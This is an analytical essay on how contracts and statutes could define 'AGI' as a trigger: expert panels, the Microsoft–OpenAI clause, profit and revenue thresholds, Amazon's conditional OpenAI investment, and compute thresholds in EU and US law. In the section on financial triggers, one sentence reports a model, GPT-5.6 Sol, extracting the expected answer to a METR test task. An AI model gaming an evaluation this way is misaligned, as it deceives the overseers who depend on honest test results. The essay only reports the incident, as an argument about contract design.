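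The panel's largest weakness was that it could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. If OpenAI had built a system that met any sensible definition and said nothing, the panel could not have ruled on it. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI, since a favourable ruling would have ended its payments to Microsoft. But it might have preferred to stay silent so that it could use the system for its own research or avoid the attention of regulators and rivals.

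If OpenAI had reached AGI without declaring it, Microsoft would have kept receiving its share of OpenAI's revenue. But Microsoft would also have remained under the limit on computing power for models it built with OpenAI's intellectual property. That limit was meant to end when OpenAI reached AGI, but it applied until AGI was "declared", and the published terms gave Microsoft no way to call the panel. The terms also didn't cover what would happen if Microsoft or a third company built AGI first.

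A drafter can partly close the gap by letting either party convene the panel, or by having the panel inspect the supplier's best internal system every six months. Suppliers would dislike showing outsiders their most valuable secrets. A milder version would let the customer request an inspection once a year and allow the panel to draw a conclusion against the supplier if it refused access.

### Expert determination

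Parties to commercial contracts have long referred technical questions to outsiders. In an expert determination, they agree to be bound by a specialist's answer to a particular question. An accountant might value a departing partner's shares, or an inspector might test whether a cargo of oil meets its specification.

Arbitration is closer to a private trial than expert determination is. An arbitrator hears evidence and argument from both sides, usually rules on law as well as fact, and makes an award that courts in more than 170 countries will enforce under the 1958 New York Convention. An expert can investigate alone and need not hold a hearing unless the contract requires one. The winner enforces the expert's finding as a term of the contract. Under English law, the loser can generally sue an expert for negligence, but not an arbitrator.

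English courts rarely reopen an expert's finding. They will do so for fraud or collusion, or if the expert materially departed from the instructions, for example by answering the wrong question. Some contracts add an exception for "manifest error", which covers only blunders so obvious that nobody could reasonably defend them. Otherwise, the finding binds the parties even if the expert answered the question badly.

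*Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001) shows how strictly a court can apply that distinction. The contract for a cargo of gasoil named a method for measuring its density. The inspector used a newer, more precise method, and the Court of Appeal held that the result did not bind the parties because they had agreed to the other one. If a firm tested the hospital supplier's model with a different harness from the one in the contract, its finding could be non-binding for the same reason, even if its harness measured the model more accurately.

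An expert whose only instruction is to decide whether a system is "AGI" can hardly depart from the instructions, so a vague trigger may produce the finding that is hardest to overturn. The losing side would probably argue that the meaning of a word in a contract is a question of law for the court. Delaware's courts, which hear many disputes over the sale of companies, generally let an expert decide specific factual matters but decide legal questions themselves unless the contract says otherwise. Defining the term in the contract avoids this dispute and leaves the expert with the kind of question that experts are good at answering.

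### The committees that rule on defaults

The Determinations Committees of the credit derivatives market are a closer model for a standing panel. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other compensates it if a named borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy, a missed payment or a forced restructuring of its debt. Until 2009, each pair of traders had to decide for themselves whether an event had occurred. That year the market's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), set up these regional committees, whose rulings bind nearly everyone who trades the standard contract.

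Ten of a full committee's fifteen voting members are dealers, mostly large banks chosen by how much they trade, and the other five are investment firms. A ruling on a credit event requires 80 per cent of the votes, or twelve out of fifteen. If neither side gets that many, three outside reviewers decide the question by majority. But if at least nine committee members voted the same way, the reviewers must be unanimous to overrule them. The committee publishes how each firm voted.

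These firms trade the contracts they rule on. The rules require them to have written procedures for handling conflicts of interest, but a bank that would gain from one answer does not have to withdraw from the decision. The main safeguards are the high majority required, the outside reviewers and the fact that the firms' interests often differ. These safeguards would be harder to copy in a licence with only two parties, where each member would have a stake in one side or the other.

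The most disputed rulings concerned Greece. In February 2012 the European Central Bank exchanged its Greek bonds for new ones exempt from the losses Greece was about to impose on private investors. Some holders of swaps argued that this had already put other investors behind the bank in the order of repayment, which would count as a restructuring. On 1 March the committee for Europe unanimously rejected the claim. Critics questioned the value of insurance that did not pay out on a country that plainly could not repay its debts, and pointed out that banks on the committee had money at stake in Greece. Eight days later Greece used a new law to force its bond exchange on private investors who had refused it, and the committee unanimously found a credit event. Sellers of protection paid out about $2.5 billion.

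On 1 March the committee had to decide whether a listed event had happened, although everybody already knew that Greece was in trouble. Using a list can miss the economic substance for a while, but it gives fifteen rival firms something they can agree on. The committee must also use public evidence. A panel on AGI would have no agreed list of events, and the best evidence would be on the supplier's computers.

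### Why five experts may be no better than one

The mathematical case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose five members each give the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

Five fairly unreliable judges thus make a panel that is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a larger panel would do better. The effect reverses if members are wrong more often than right. If each member were right 30 per cent of the time, the panel would be right only 16 per cent of the time.

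The improvement depends on members making their errors independently, and members of an AGI panel would probably all see the same demonstration and file of test results from the supplier. Suppose that file gives a true picture of the system 80 per cent of the time, and each member reads it correctly five times in six. Each member is still right 70 per cent of the time, but the panel is now right only about 78 per cent of the time. Adding members cannot raise this above 80 per cent, because they would all read the same file, which is misleading in the other 20 per cent of cases. Money spent on a separate set of tests would do more good than a sixth and seventh expert.

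A panel can also fail because its members define AGI differently. All five members might know every fact about a system that does most office tasks well but has replaced few workers. If two of them define AGI by tasks and three by the replacement of workers, the panel decides by three votes to two that the system is not AGI. If one of those three retires and the successor defines AGI by tasks, the panel reaches the opposite decision about the same system. Nobody has made a factual mistake, and more evidence would not change any vote, because the parties settled the result when they chose the members.

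Even a shared definition can produce contradictory results if it has several parts, as when a contract requires a system to be autonomous, outperform professionals and cover most office work.

| Member | Autonomous? | Outperforms professionals? | Covers most office work? | AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | No |
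| E | No | No | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

If the panel votes on each part separately, the system passes all three by three votes to two, but if it votes once on the whole question, the system fails by four votes to one. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. A contract can prevent a dispute over the result by stating whether the panel votes on each part or on the whole question.

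Repeated applications also raise the chance of a mistaken approval. If a supplier applies four times with a system that is not AGI, and the original panel is wrong 16 per cent of the time with independent errors, the chance of at least one mistaken approval is about 51 per cent. The licence should therefore limit how often the supplier can reapply without a substantially new system.

For the hospital licence, the customer and the supplier could each name one panel member, and those two could choose three more who own no shares in either company. To keep their judgements somewhat independent, the members would test the system separately and write down their verdicts before discussing them. They would also publish their reasons so that a court could check whether they had followed the definition. The parties might struggle to find suitable members, because many people who know enough to judge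 an advanced AI system work for or advise an AI company, or hope to.

### Was GPT-6 Astra AGI?

In September 2026, a little over four months after Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their clause, several prominent people and organisations gave their views on whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Their answers give some idea of what a panel would have faced.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing on 3 September by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack account quoted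 in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term that OpenAI could now use without consequence.

Under the October 2025 terms, the same remarks could have started a dispute worth billions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, so Microsoft could have argued that OpenAI's president was only giving an opinion. OpenAI would probably have stopped him from making the remarks unless it wanted the panel to meet. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* counts 129 days between the amended deal and the welcome to the AGI era, and treats the change as a move from a claim that people could test to a mood that they can't. The dates do not prove that the amendment led to the welcome, but ending the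 clause did make a casual claim of AGI much safer.

Brockman did not define AGI at the briefing, but he had come close earlier in the year, when he said OpenAI was "70 to 80%" of the way there. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that he expected an AI with uneven abilities that could still do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. That is a demanding standard for a model that completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index.

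Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". His post congratulated OpenAI and gave the number of Nvidia processors behind Astra and the number on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*), but it did not mention a test. In 2023, according to HotNews.ro's *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit*, he had described AGI as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence reasonably well, which Astra arguably can. In the spring of 2026, however, he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, so by that account Astra could not have marked its arrival in September. R&D World reports that he then had in mind an AI agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

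Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. The question was fair because Nvidia sells the chips, but such an incentive would not make Huang's claim false. Marcus relied on a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, for a bet about AI progress by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of general ability. Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

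Three of the ten tasks require work at the level of a Pulitzer-winning book, an Oscar-winning screenplay and a Nobel-winning discovery. Since a system may fail only two tasks, it must pass at least one of these three, which hardly any human could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that such tasks look more like signs of superintelligence. It also points out that Marcus helped develop the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. Marcus published his list long before Astra, so he did not invent it to exclude the model, but his choice between the two definitions affected how far Astra seemed to fall short.

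ARC Prize, the foundation behind the puzzle test that Astra had nearly solved, also declined to call the model AGI. It found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reported. ARC Prize looks for the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and it considers success in closed games to be evidence of that ability, but not enough evidence on its own. A contract could similarly require a certain test score before the panel is called, while leaving the decision to the panel.

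The AGI Society published its review on 10 September. The society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a threshold, and that there is no generally accepted test of AGI. Its reviewers compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, including Turing's conversation game, the Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which a system must do ordinary human jobs. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities these tests cover.

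| Who | Verdict on Astra | Definition behind it | Interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Yes, as a personal view | Earlier in 2026: almost any intellectual task on a computer | President of the company that sells Astra |
| Huang | Yes | None given; his earlier ones were easier to meet | Sells the chips used to train it |
| Marcus | No | Eight of ten difficult tasks | A public bet and a reputation as a critic |
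| ARC Prize | Not enough evidence | Efficient learning, including outside closed games | Its own test is the main evidence |
| AGI Society | No accepted test to settle it | Comparison with many proposed tests | A research society for the field |

If the five had sat as a panel, two would have voted in favour, two would have refused and one would have asked for a better question. They disagreed mostly about how much a system has to do to qualify, which further tests of Astra could not have resolved. The two who said yes also had the clearest commercial interest in that answer. If the hospital licence had a panel, the supplier would try to appoint people who thought like Huang, and the customer would look for people who thought like Marcus.

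### Triggers that depend on a forecast or an opinion

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it. This promise depends on a prediction, typically that the rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

The charter does not say who estimates that chance, so in practice OpenAI does, although it would lose its business by keeping the promise. The outcome can hardly prove the estimate wrong. If OpenAI gave a rival a 40 per cent chance and the rival succeeded, the forecast might still have been reasonable, since things with a 40 per cent chance happen quite often. Hundreds of predictions would reveal a forecaster's bias, but this promise needs only one about each rival. The rival would also struggle to enforce the promise, because the charter is a statement of principles and not a contract with OpenAI's competitors.

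The two-year condition also works badly in a close race. Suppose four rival companies are equally advanced and there is an 80 per cent chance that one of them will build AGI within two years, ahead of OpenAI. Each then has a 20 per cent chance of being first, so none reaches 50 per cent, although AGI is probably near. If "success" only means building AGI within two years, whether or not first, several rivals could pass 50 per cent at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which to assist. The promise makes most sense when one careful project is far ahead, but such a project needs help the least.

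If OpenAI adopted Brockman's view that Astra is already AGI, the promise would no longer apply, because no rival could build AGI first. The company could thus escape its most expensive public commitment on the strength of its president's personal opinion, without showing that Astra met the charter's definition.

A trigger can also depend on what a large group of experts believes. Suppose the hospital licence ended once most of a panel of 100 AI researchers agreed that AGI existed, under a written definition that required AI to outperform a good professional in every office occupation.

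A majority vote can settle a question that nobody has yet designed a test for, and members can consider evidence that did not exist when the parties signed. The written definition also removes some of the disagreement that divided commentators on Astra. But because the definition says "every", one occupation where AI falls short can delay the decision for years, and members may differ on how strictly to read the word.

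Such a delay could cost one side hundreds of millions of dollars, and chance alone could decide the date. If 48 per cent of all AI researchers believed that AGI had arrived, a random panel of 100 would still have a majority in favour about three times in ten. A contract could reduce this risk by requiring 60 per cent in favour, or a majority in two votes a year apart, but either rule would delay the recognition of AGI.

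## Profit and revenue as the trigger

The supplier and its customer could avoid the need for a panel by agreeing that the licence ends when earnings reach a set amount. An accountant can calculate what a company earned last year without having to define intelligence. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly moved in this direction in 2023, when they added the "Sufficient AGI" test to their agreement. By most accounts, however, that test depended on what OpenAI's systems would be able to earn, which can't be determined from financial records alone.

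### Earning power and earnings

According to the report that Willison quotes, the test was whether the AI had the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to early investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder states that the AI did not have to make the money for the clause to take effect.

Much of the early coverage missed the difference between earning a profit and showing that a system could earn it. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* reported that the two companies would regard a model as AGI once it broke the $100 billion profit mark, and reasoned that this was far off because OpenAI was heading for a loss of about $5 billion in 2024. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* came to a similar view because OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. That would follow if OpenAI had to earn the money first. If it only had to show that its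 systems could earn the money, it might pass with a persuasive forecast despite large losses.

Small changes in assumptions can decide whether such a forecast reaches $100 billion. Suppose OpenAI expected a new system to make a profit of $6 billion in its first year on sale. If profit grew by 10 per cent a year, the total over ten years would be about $96 billion, just short of the threshold. At 11 per cent, it would be just over $100 billion. The choice of period matters even more. With no time limit, a product that made a steady $5 billion a year would qualify after 20 years. If the forecaster discounted future profits by 10 per cent a year, because money later is worth less than money now, the same product's profits would be worth only $50 billion in total, and it would never qualify.

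Microsoft's right to approve the method was therefore valuable, since an agreed method could have set the growth rate, the period and the discount. Neither company has published such a method. Axios' *OpenAI's new Microsoft deal opens door to Amazon* (2026) reports that both found the AGI trigger too vague by the time they dropped it, so adding a financial threshold had apparently not made it clear enough.

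### Where the $100 billion came from

The figure came from the way OpenAI raised money. In 2019 the non-profit set up a subsidiary that capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. Fortune (2023) reported that the cap for the first investors was about 100 times their investment. Such a high cap rested on the premise that a company that built AGI would be by far the most valuable in the world.

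Microsoft's multiples were lower, at 20 for its first $1 billion and six for the $12 billion it added later, for a total of $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same figure from Microsoft's planning documents of early 2023, which became public in court in May 2026. This is good evidence for the figure, but only press reports support the claim that it also served as a test of AGI.

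If Microsoft had invested twice as much on the same terms, its cap would have been $184 billion, and OpenAI would have needed systems with twice the earning power to reach "AGI". The threshold would also have risen without new investment. After five of the agreed 20 per cent yearly increases, the $60 billion cap from 2023 would have been about $149 billion, and Microsoft's total cap about $181 billion. The Decoder noted in 2025 that the figure in the test was already above $92 billion, which suggests that it rose with the caps. If so, a system could have qualified as AGI one year but not the next, even if its abilities had not changed.

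The financial threshold makes more sense as protection for an investor than as a definition of AGI. Once OpenAI had systems that could generate enough profit to pay Microsoft everything it was due, Microsoft could afford to lose its exclusive rights, whether or not those systems were generally intelligent. The companies have not confirmed this reading, but it would explain why they chose a sum with so little connection to the charter's definition.

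The basis for the figure disappeared in October 2025, when OpenAI turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on investors' profits. The phrase "maximum total profits" then no longer referred to anything. The companies could have kept the $100 billion figure, but they would have needed a new reason for it. By February 2026, Microsoft's investment had outgrown the old limit on paper. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before new investment, according to GeekWire, which made Microsoft's 27 per cent stake worth about $197 billion. OpenAI was still losing money, so that valuation reflected hopes for its future systems more than profits from its existing ones.

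### The case for money

A contract that refers to money actually earned is harder to cheat than one that refers to test results. Executives who falsify audited accounts can go to prison. A model can sometimes find the answer to a test task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted the expected answer to one of METR's, but it can't earn $100 billion from customers that way.

With a financial trigger, the drafter also doesn't need to list tasks. One customer pays for hospital billing and another for translation, and the supplier's revenue weights each kind of work by what buyers will pay for it. Reliability and running costs count automatically, because a system that does nine jobs well and ruins the tenth will lose customers, and one that costs more than the staff it would replace will make no profit.

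A financial threshold also becomes outdated more slowly than a benchmark. At 3 per cent inflation, $100 billion loses about a fifth of its value in seven years, and a contract can correct for that by linking the threshold to a price index.

### Profit without better AI

Suppose an AI company has 1.2 billion users and makes a profit of $40 a year on each of them from subscriptions and advertising. That is $48 billion a year, so its total profit would reach $100 billion after two years and one month, even if its model stayed the same throughout. Apple has made roughly $100 billion in profit in a single year, mostly from phones and related services.

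The number of users in this example is close to ChatGPT's. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* mentions a July 2026 report that ChatGPT was approaching 1 billion weekly users. OpenAI is much further from making a profit of $40 per user, as its accounts below show, but better advertising or cheaper chips could bring it closer without making the model more capable.

If a contract counted only the profit from work that people used to do, someone would have to decide how much of a $20 subscription replaces a tutor or a secretary and how much is entertainment. That would bring back the expert judgement that the parties had hoped to avoid.

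### Better AI without profit

Competition can produce the opposite error. Suppose a system that does most office work would earn its developer $100 billion a year if nobody else had one. In a standard model that goes back to the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, firms with the same costs each choose how much to sell, and the price falls as they sell more in total. With n firms and demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises, each firm earns this fraction of what a single firm would:

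4 / (n + 1)²

Two firms would therefore make about $44 billion a year each, and four would make $16 billion each. A single firm would reach a total of $100 billion in one year, while each of the four would need more than six years, even though the capability is the same in both cases. If the firms compete on price instead, and any one of them could serve the whole market, the price falls to cost, so even two firms make no profit and customers get nearly all the benefit.

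Real markets fall between these cases, because customers dislike switching and models differ. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two models on 30 July 2026 and presented the cuts as better performance for the money. Under the 2023 test, Microsoft and OpenAI would have had to agree whether a system's "ability" to earn meant what it would make with no competitors or against its actual rivals.

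A developer can also keep its best system for its own research. A model like the unreleased one behind OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof has running costs but no sales, so a company's most capable system could appear in its accounts only as an expense. A test of earning power works better here than a test of earned profit, because a forecaster can estimate what the system would make if it were for sale. But the forecaster would need access to the system, and a developer that wanted to hide what it can do could refuse.

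### How a supplier can move its profit

Suppose the hospital licence ends once the supplier's AI division makes an annual profit of $10 billion. In the fourth year, the division has revenue of $30 billion and costs of $21 billion, so its profit of $9 billion is $1 billion short. The supplier wants to end the licence, and any one of the steps in this example would bring the profit up to $10 billion.

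| What the supplier can change | Step | Profit after it |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Postpone a $2 billion training run until January | $11 billion |
| Cost allocation | Charge $1.5 billion of shared data-centre costs to the cloud division | $10.5 billion |
| Depreciation | Spread the cost of $12 billion of new chips over six years instead of three | $11 billion |
| Pricing | Raise prices by 5 per cent, if no customer leaves | $10.5 billion |
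| Timing | Bring $1.2 billion of sales forward from January, at little extra cost | About $10.2 billion |

Companies also take such steps for ordinary reasons, which makes bad faith hard to prove. An auditor checks whether the accounts follow the rules, not whether the supplier had a good business reason to postpone a training run. Buyers and sellers of companies already fight over similar questions in court when part of the price depends on later earnings.

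A company can stay below a profit threshold even more easily, because it can always pay for a larger training run. If a safety duty began at $10 billion of profit, a developer could avoid it for years by spending everything on more capable systems. The duty would then apply last to the developers advancing fastest.

The parties can limit some of this by fixing the accounting methods at signing and using a three-year average. They also have to specify which measure of profit they mean. In October 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed its prospectus for a stock market listing. According to Khaama Press' *Anthropic IPO*, the prospectus showed a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year but an operating loss of only $693 million. About $72.4 billion of the net loss came from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which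 holders can exchange for shares.

Those notes become more valuable as the company does, and the company has to record the increase as a loss. Anthropic's operating loss had fallen from $2.14 billion a year earlier, and its revenue had grown about fourteenfold. The company would have moved further from meeting a net-profit trigger in a half-year when its business improved by almost any other measure.

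### OpenAI's revenue and its losses

OpenAI's finances show how far apart revenue and profit can be. Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* summarises unaudited figures that The Wall Street Journal reported from documents OpenAI had sent to investors.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | Direction, for a trigger based on it |
|---|---|---|---|
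| Revenue | About $6.7 billion, from the growth rate | About $10 billion | Closer |
| Operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion | Further away |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | Closer |

The third quarter's revenue comes to about $40 billion at an annual rate. If the licence's supplier had the same accounts, a clause set at $30 billion of annualised revenue would have ended the licence, while a clause that waited for the first annual profit would have been far from taking effect. With roughly 1 billion weekly users, the revenue is about $40 a year per user, including what businesses pay. The operating loss is about $44 per user, compared with the $40 profit in the example above.

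OpenAI's forecasts look worse still. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* relays reports that the company expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and negative free cash flow totalling nearly $280 billion from 2026 to 2030. Free cash flow is the cash left after a company has paid for its operations and investments. It differs from profit because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over several years when they calculate profit.

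The phrase "total profits" also leaves unclear whether earlier losses count. If they do, a company that had lost $280 billion by the end of 2030 and then made $48 billion a year would need almost eight more years to reach $100 billion. If only profitable years count, it would need just over two.

Revenue is harder than profit for a supplier to manipulate by shifting costs or delaying research. But a supplier can raise revenue by selling below cost, and investors may cover the losses for a long time. It can also invest in its own customers, who then spend the money on its models. Drafters have to specify whether sales through a cloud company count at the full price or only at the supplier's share, and whether "annual revenue" means twelve months of sales or one month's sales multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's 2026 revenue is forecast at $36 billion, but its annualised rate is reportedly above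 $40 billion, so on these figures it would meet a $40 billion threshold only under the second definition. Some statutes also use revenue, but mainly to limit duties to large companies.

A trigger based on market value would have given a different result. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* reported that OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in the autumn of 2026, while its quarterly losses were still growing.

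### Nadella's growth rate and Suleyman's million

Satya Nadella's test is growth of 10 per cent a year in the world economy, which no single company could produce through its accounting. The world economy normally grows by about 3 per cent a year and doubles in roughly 23 years. At 10 per cent, it would double in just over seven. Individual countries have grown that fast without advanced AI, as China did for years, but the world as a whole has not in modern records, so the test is unlikely to be triggered falsely.

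Nadella's condition is much more likely to miss advanced AI if businesses adopt it slowly. Suppose AI takes over all the office work in an economy where such work makes up a third of all labour, and the workers move to the remaining jobs. In a simple model with no other bottlenecks, output rises by half. If the change takes ten years, annual growth rises by about 4 percentage points to about 7 per cent, and the condition is not met. If equally capable AI takes over the work in five years, annual growth is almost 12 per cent and the condition is met.

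The test is also awkward for a licence because it does not identify whose AI caused the growth. The hospital-software company could lose its models because AI from its supplier's rival had transformed manufacturing. Whose AI caused the growth would matter much less to a government deciding when to reform taxes or welfare.

Mustafa Suleyman, now at Microsoft, proposed a test of a single AI system in 2023, when he ran Inflection. Someone gives the system $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. The system has to find a product that people want, get it manufactured, and sell it, with little human help beyond formal approvals. Suleyman meant the test to identify a stage of practical ability that he placed before full AGI.

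The test covers more of a real job than most benchmarks do, and its result can be read from a bank balance. But a single success may be luck. In a fair game of chance, a player with no skill who starts with $100,000 and stops at $1 million or at nothing has a 10 per cent chance of reaching the million. A supplier that made 22 such attempts would have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, which it could then publish. A risky bet on a fashionable product works in much the same way. If the contract instead required ten successes in 20 attempts, luck alone would produce that result in fewer than one in 100,000 sets of 20, although the tester would have to put up $2 million.

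Many capable systems competing in the same shops would also drive down each other's profits, so the test would become harder to pass as such systems spread. The test needs a rule on conduct as well, because a system that makes its million by deceiving customers has not shown commercial skill.

| Test | What it measures | Who can move the result | How it could miss the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
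| Sufficient AGI (2023) | A forecast for a firm's systems | Whoever chooses the method and assumptions | The forecaster assumes strong competition |
| Annual profit | A firm | The firm, through spending and accounting | The firm spends everything on research |
| Annual revenue | A firm | The firm, through pricing and deals | The firm keeps its best system internal |
| Nadella's 10 per cent | The world economy | No single company | Businesses adopt AI slowly |
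| Suleyman's $1 million | A system, with some luck | Whoever runs the test and picks the attempts | Equally capable systems compete for the same buyers |

### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

On 25 February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report by The Information about another large investment in OpenAI. Under terms still being negotiated, Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and a further $35 billion if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares on a stock exchange. The Information cited unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report.

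The companies signed two days later, and the filings confirm part of the report. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) describes a commitment to buy $35 billion of shares once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. Amazon could also buy some or all of them earlier. The obligation would lapse at the end of 2028. The filing does not mention AGI.

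The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls the milestone a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the public copy omits the definition as confidential and not material. OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days of the event, and Amazon had to buy the remaining shares within five business days of receiving the notice. Amazon and OpenAI could presumably check whether the milestone had been met, and a Delaware court could read the full text in a dispute. Other investors could not tell whether the $35 billion depended on a test of AI, a revenue target or something else.

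On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire, which reported the remark, reasonably took it as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI milestone. But the remark is compatible with one, because Altman was describing deals that stop at AGI, as Microsoft's rights were to do, and Amazon's payment would have started then.

Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July. PYMNTS, citing Amazon's filing of 31 July, reports that Amazon invested $13.7 billion of the conditional money in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. In June, OpenAI had submitted a confidential draft for a listing, but under the contract a planned listing did not oblige Amazon to invest until OpenAI had published its registration statement.

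Amazon's second-quarter payment of $13.7 billion appears to have been voluntary, because a Mandatory Funding Event would normally have required it to buy all the remaining shares within days. It could still have been mandatory, since the contract allowed a partial purchase where the law prevented a full one, and the companies redacted part of the sentence on mandatory purchases. The public documents don't show why Amazon bought the last $21.3 billion of shares. OpenAI may have reached the secret milestone in July, or Amazon may have decided to buy the rest anyway.

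## Training compute and company size as legal thresholds

A legislature has to publish the point at which a duty begins so that companies can tell whether it applies to them, whereas Amazon and OpenAI could keep their milestone confidential. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have done this for advanced AI without defining AGI. Their laws use thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. The three states also consider the developer's revenue. The laws refer to generality only loosely. California's, for example, covers models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, but doesn't compare them with what people can do.

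### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". As the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out, a model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold applies to each model, not to the company as a whole, so a provider may have models both above and below it.

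The Commission uses a lower threshold to help decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. It looks for models that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or make images or video from text. It treats these criteria only as an indication. A model trained with ten times as much compute is still not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

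A provider can also dispute the 10^25 presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it may argue in its notification to the Commission that the model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. The provider must send this notification within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate training compute before the main training run, because they allocate computing power in advance.

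The guidelines make that argument hard to win. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It cannot rely on its safeguards, and it must comply while the Commission considers the case. Under a similar rule, the hospital licence would end at a score of 90 per cent unless the customer could prove that the system was unable to do the work. Reaching that score would put the burden of proof on the customer, but the parties could still dispute the capability itself.

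The Commission can also extend the rules to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure. Its powers to fine providers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect.

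### Two thresholds in three American states

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Its compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. President Biden used the same figure in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA, has two tiers. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer must publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new model above that threshold, covering, for example, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous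 calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that includes their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

New York's original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The legislature then replaced this test with California's revenue test, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

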